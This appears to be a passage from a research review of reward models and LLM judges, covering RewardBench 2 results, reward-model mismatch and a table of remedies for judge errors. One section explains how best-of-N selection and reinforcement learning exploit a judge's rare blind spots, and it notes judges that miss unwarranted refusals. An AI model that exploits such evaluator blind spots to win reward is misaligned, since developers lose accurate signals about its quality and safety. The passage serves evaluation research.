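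Xu and colleagues then used the combined judge to train a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. Training with the reward model alone raised the chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%. The differences are small, and other language models judged overall quality in the tests, so the results don't show whether the chatbot became more correct or safer.

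### Does a more accurate judge help in use?

Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results in an experiment where one small model, Tulu 3 8B, answered prompts from seven public tests. The factuality score was the best predictor overall, and the maths score predicted results in both maths and coding especially well. None of the seven tests measures safety, so the correlation doesn't show that a judge with a high score will select safe answers.

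The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 points on nine tests. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score was a useful warning of poor results only when it was very low. Among reward models well matched to the Tulu model, those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similar results, about as good as the 60.3 points that Tulu's developers had reached with a simpler training method on the same preference data.

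A mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot hurt results much more. Even with high-scoring reward models, results dropped sharply when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu, though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Changing a setting that controls how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point didn't remove the gap. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the chatbot. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the top scorer.

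One reason why accuracy on pairs may not carry over is that selection and training seek out a judge's rare mistakes. Suppose a judge is nearly always right but gives its highest scores to one particular kind of wrong answer, which makes up 2% of what a model writes. In a test with one random wrong answer per pair, this blind spot would cost the judge only a few points at most. In best-of-16 selection, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is of this kind is

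$$1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 28\%$$

and the judge would choose it every time. Reinforcement learning can make such answers more common still.

Reasoning judges can also have such blind spots. In the 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judge had one for unwarranted refusals, and the larger judge shared it. A second LLM judge may therefore miss the same problem, so checking a trained model requires questions with known answers, harmless requests it should fulfil, and people to read some of its answers.

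### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists remedies that improved results in a direct comparison. It leaves out reweighting a judge's criteria, which nearly solved RM-Bench's hard pairs but may have done so by penalising longer responses.

| Cause of the errors | Remedy | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge hasn't worked out the solution | Longer reasoning | Reasoning pairs, 77.1% to 96.1% (Jayarao and colleagues) | Safety rose only from 84.2% to 87.7% |
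| The judge doesn't know the answer | A correct reference answer | GPT-4o's kappa, 0.30 to 0.83 on questions it couldn't answer (Krumdick and colleagues) | Wrong references do harm |
| Position bias | A reward for being right in both orders | Reversals, 36.8% to 28.7% (Whitehouse and colleagues) | No gain in single-order accuracy |
| A reward model follows polished style | A reasoning judge for unfamiliar pairs | Hard RM-Bench pairs, 44.9% to 65.3% (Xu and colleagues) | Slower, with little effect on safety |
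| Apologies and other cues in safety pairs | A panel with opposing biases | Less sensitive than single judges (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) | Apologies and order still matter |
| The judge applies a different safety policy | A written rubric | Safety pairs, 84.2% to 95.3% (Jayarao and colleagues) | Each set had its own rubric |
| A good test score doesn't carry over to training | A reward model built from the model being trained | Mismatched reward models gave much worse results (Malik and colleagues) | Blind spots remain |
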